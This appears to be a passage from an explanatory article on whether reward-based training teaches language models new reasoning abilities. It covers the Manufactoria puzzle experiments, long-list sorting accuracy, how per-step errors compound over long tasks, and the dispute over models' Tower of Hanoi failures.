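By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, a method known as distillation, did better than the original model at every number of attempts tested. Distillation is a form of imitation, so the training data can include steps that the student would never have tried, whereas in GRPO the model can learn only from its own attempts.

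But reward training doesn't always reduce what a model can do in many attempts. In activity scheduling, rewarding the number of activities increased, from 14 to 64 per cent, the share of problems with at least one correct sequence in 256 attempts. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained to reason at length with standard versions of the same models, allowing both the same total amount of text. The two did about equally well on a standard mathematics benchmark, but the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty.

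### A puzzle language that was new to the model

The best evidence for new abilities comes from problems that a model never solves before training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a benchmark designed to include such problems. One part is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build a factory that accepts or rejects robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured squares. The factory can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and route the robot according to the colour at the front.

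Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for these factories and generated new puzzles, so no model could have read the solutions. In the main experiment, the model had to write a program that accepts tapes containing a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B, another small model from Alibaba, solved none of these puzzles with 128 attempts at each.

The model made no progress when trained using GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, because every attempt failed. Rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed let the model start learning, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01 per cent of programs fully correct.

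The researchers therefore combined the two rewards, starting with partial credit for test cases and then switching to pass or fail. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1 per cent of programs were correct. Then the success rate rose suddenly, and the trained model solved all the test puzzles of this type.

The partial credit mattered because it produced the first few complete successes. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 attempts. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, about four programs per step are correct, and GRPO can reinforce them. At 0.01 per cent, a correct program appears only about once every 13 steps.

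This result shows that reward can take a model from almost never solving a type of problem to always solving it. It is less clear whether the procedure was entirely new. If the original model failed 128 times on each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate could still have been as high as about 0.02 per cent (3/12,800). Its training text also probably covered recognising patterns in text, so it may have learned to express a known method in an unfamiliar language. Sun and colleagues argue that the puzzles require strategies unlike those of ordinary programming.

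Partial credit, a form of shaped reward, didn't always work. On a harder type of Manufactoria puzzle, the model learned to pass a few more test cases but never wrote a correct program. Training on other puzzles first sometimes worked instead. Starting with a related pattern-matching task led to near-complete success on the main task, but starting with an equally difficult number-comparison task did not.

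The warm-up reward in Manufactoria and the sorting reward in activity scheduling both scored only part of what the researchers wanted. But a program that passes more tests is usually closer to a correct program, whereas a sorted list is not an acceptable schedule. This may be why the model could build on the warm-up reward but not on the sorting reward.

### Where the learned skill transferred

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues used a second set of problems, in which the model writes a program that simulates objects bouncing inside a polygon and gives an object's position at a certain time. They trained the same small model for 300 steps on 6,000 basic problems of six types, such as rotating containers or several objects at once. The model could solve some of these before training, so a pass-or-fail reward was enough.

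| Test problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy, one level above basic | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| Two types of motion combined | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions, such as a perfectly repeating path | Near zero |

The results on combined problems are the most impressive, because the model had practised each type of motion separately and had solved almost none of the combined problems before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in programming, because a programmer can often join the code for two features without a new idea.

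The drop on harder problems means that the model had not learned to write a general simulator. The laws of motion are the same at every level, and a correct simulator should also handle a repeating path like any other. Numerical errors may account for part of the drop, since harder problems involve more collisions and each collision can magnify a small error. Even so, the earlier neural networks showed a similar pattern, doing well on problems similar to their training problems and worse on less similar ones.

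### Fairer comparisons and teacher guidance

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure progress. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, point out that many reports give the trained model more attempts than the original model. When they and others matched the number of attempts and the test conditions, several well-known gains shrank or disappeared. Some benchmark problems had also appeared in the models' earlier training data, so a correct answer could come from memory, a problem that freshly generated lists avoid.

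Tu and colleagues leave open the possibility that reward can add abilities. They cite studies that report new solutions after much longer training, or after extra reward for correct answers to which the model assigns low probability. The second approach is similar to UREX, the method Nachum and colleagues used in 2016 to keep their controllers from forgetting rare successes.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher scores on both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from three families. Its method finds problems that a model rarely or never solves, provides targeted help from a teacher on them, and then applies reward. The higher scores are evidence against a fixed limit on what training can achieve, but not about reward alone, because the teacher supplied some of the reasoning.

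These results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues. A pass-or-fail reward mainly makes success more frequent on problems a model already solves occasionally. If the model never solves a problem, the reward has no effect until partial credit, related practice or a teacher produces a first success. Any modern language model can already sort at least occasionally, because its training data includes explanations of how to do it.

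### Sorting long lists

A model that can sort may still make mistakes on a long list. In Herbold's tests of seven language models from early 2025, most mistakes on ordinary numbers and words were not ordering errors. The table gives separate scores for order and for keeping the original items, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Order | Keeping the items |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.997 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4o | 0.986 | 0.955 |
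| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.998 | 0.912 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.989 | 0.709 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 0.823 | 0.694 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always put the items it wrote in the right order, but it left some out or added others. It was no better at including exactly the right items on a set of diagnostic tasks, where it scored 0.913, although half of those tasks only required it to repeat an already sorted list. This suggests the model had more trouble copying long lists than comparing items.

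Models that write out their reasoning before answering did not consistently score higher. Two of them, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, came first and last, while GPT-4o came second without this step. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it gets all t steps right with probability p^t. If p is 99.9 per cent, it completes 1,000 steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time. So a model can have learned a procedure and still usually fail at a long task.

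The choice of procedure then affects accuracy as well as speed. Suppose a model has to sort 256 items in writing. It could write the next smallest item each time, which takes 256 steps, or write every comparison that merge sort or insertion sort makes. The table shows the chance that the model finishes without an error, counting each item or comparison as one step.

| Method | Steps on a random list | At 99.9% per step | At 99.99% per step |
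|---|---|---|---|
| Next smallest item | 256 | 77% | 97% |
| Merge sort | About 1,700 | 18% | 84% |
| Insertion sort | About 16,600 | Less than 0.00001% | 19% |

The comparison makes the first method look better than it is, because finding the smallest of 256 items is harder than comparing two. But it shows why a model that faithfully carries out insertion sort may do worse than one that combines many comparisons in a single step.

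Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that a model completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, this gives 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy, 693 at 99.9 per cent and 6,931 at 99.99 per cent. So a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy can make the longest manageable task ten times as long.

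To measure this, they designed a task in which the model doesn't have to work out what to do. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of its common words a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best of a group of open models answering without written reasoning, was still correct in fewer than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

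The formula overestimated performance because accuracy fell during the task. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was still somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text alone caused some errors. Accuracy fell further as more of the earlier answers were wrong. Larger models had this problem too, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

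These reasoning models also handled far more steps in a single response. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, which was built on it using reward training, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed over 2,100, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. If each model's accuracy was the same at every step, GPT-5's was about 99.97 per cent and Claude 4 Sonnet's about 99.84 per cent. Training and written reasoning changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but long execution improved greatly without any new procedure.

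Li and colleagues' sorter avoided part of this problem because its environment stored the exact state. A language model working in text has to read its current state from what it has already written, including any mistakes.

### The Tower of Hanoi and its critics

Shojaee and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the reasoning models of early 2025. They asked the models to write out every move for puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. The models solved small puzzles but failed almost completely beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

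Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Performance did not improve on the Tower of Hanoi or on a checker-jumping puzzle. The researchers see this as a serious limitation in the models' ability to follow logical steps.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blames the design of the tests. In one puzzle, the models had to take pairs of people across a river in a boat, under rules about who may be together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet every response counted as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) criticises the same unsolvable cases. Lawsen also argues that models sometimes stop early because the list of moves is so long, and he cites a response that gives this reason.

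The limit on response length cannot explain the first failures on the Tower of Hanoi. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, while the models could write 64,000. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before the limit and suggests that they misjudged how much they could write. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the models also made wrong moves, and that the first usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks.

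A constant error rate per move can look like a sudden collapse in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of its attempts with eight disks. If its accuracy per move stayed the same, it would solve about 3.3 per cent with nine disks, which is less than one of the 25 attempts the researchers ran. They report that every attempt with nine disks failed.

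Adding disks also seems to have made individual moves less reliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. If the error rate per move were constant, the number of disks would not affect when the first mistake occurs.

The models failed differently on the river puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable cases in a later version of their paper, but the models still mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. They typically made a mistake by the fourth or fifth crossing. Even at 99 per cent accuracy per crossing, a model would complete all 11 about 90 per cent of the time, so accumulated small errors can't explain the failures. The models probably lacked a reliable method for this puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of it in training.

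### Writing the program instead

To test whether models could solve the Tower of Hanoi without listing every move, Lawsen asked several of them for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. The programs took fewer than 5,000 tokens, while writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen says he ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had failed on much smaller puzzles when it had to list the moves.

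Shojaee and colleagues reply that this solution is well known and probably appears in the models' training data, so a correct program does not prove that a model reasoned. They compare accepting a program to letting a student use software in an integration exam. The objection is fair if the aim is to test whether a model can carry out a long procedure itself. But Lawsen's result shows that failing to list the moves is not evidence that a model hasn't learned the algorithm.

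The same applies to sorting. A model that can run code needs only one call to a built-in sorting function, and the program will make every comparison correctly whatever the length of the list. Herbold found remarks in some summaries of o3-mini's reasoning that Python's sorting function would be more convenient. But a model that has to write out 256 items in the program can still leave one out, and the program will then sort an incomplete list. The program can avoid this by reading the items directly from a file.
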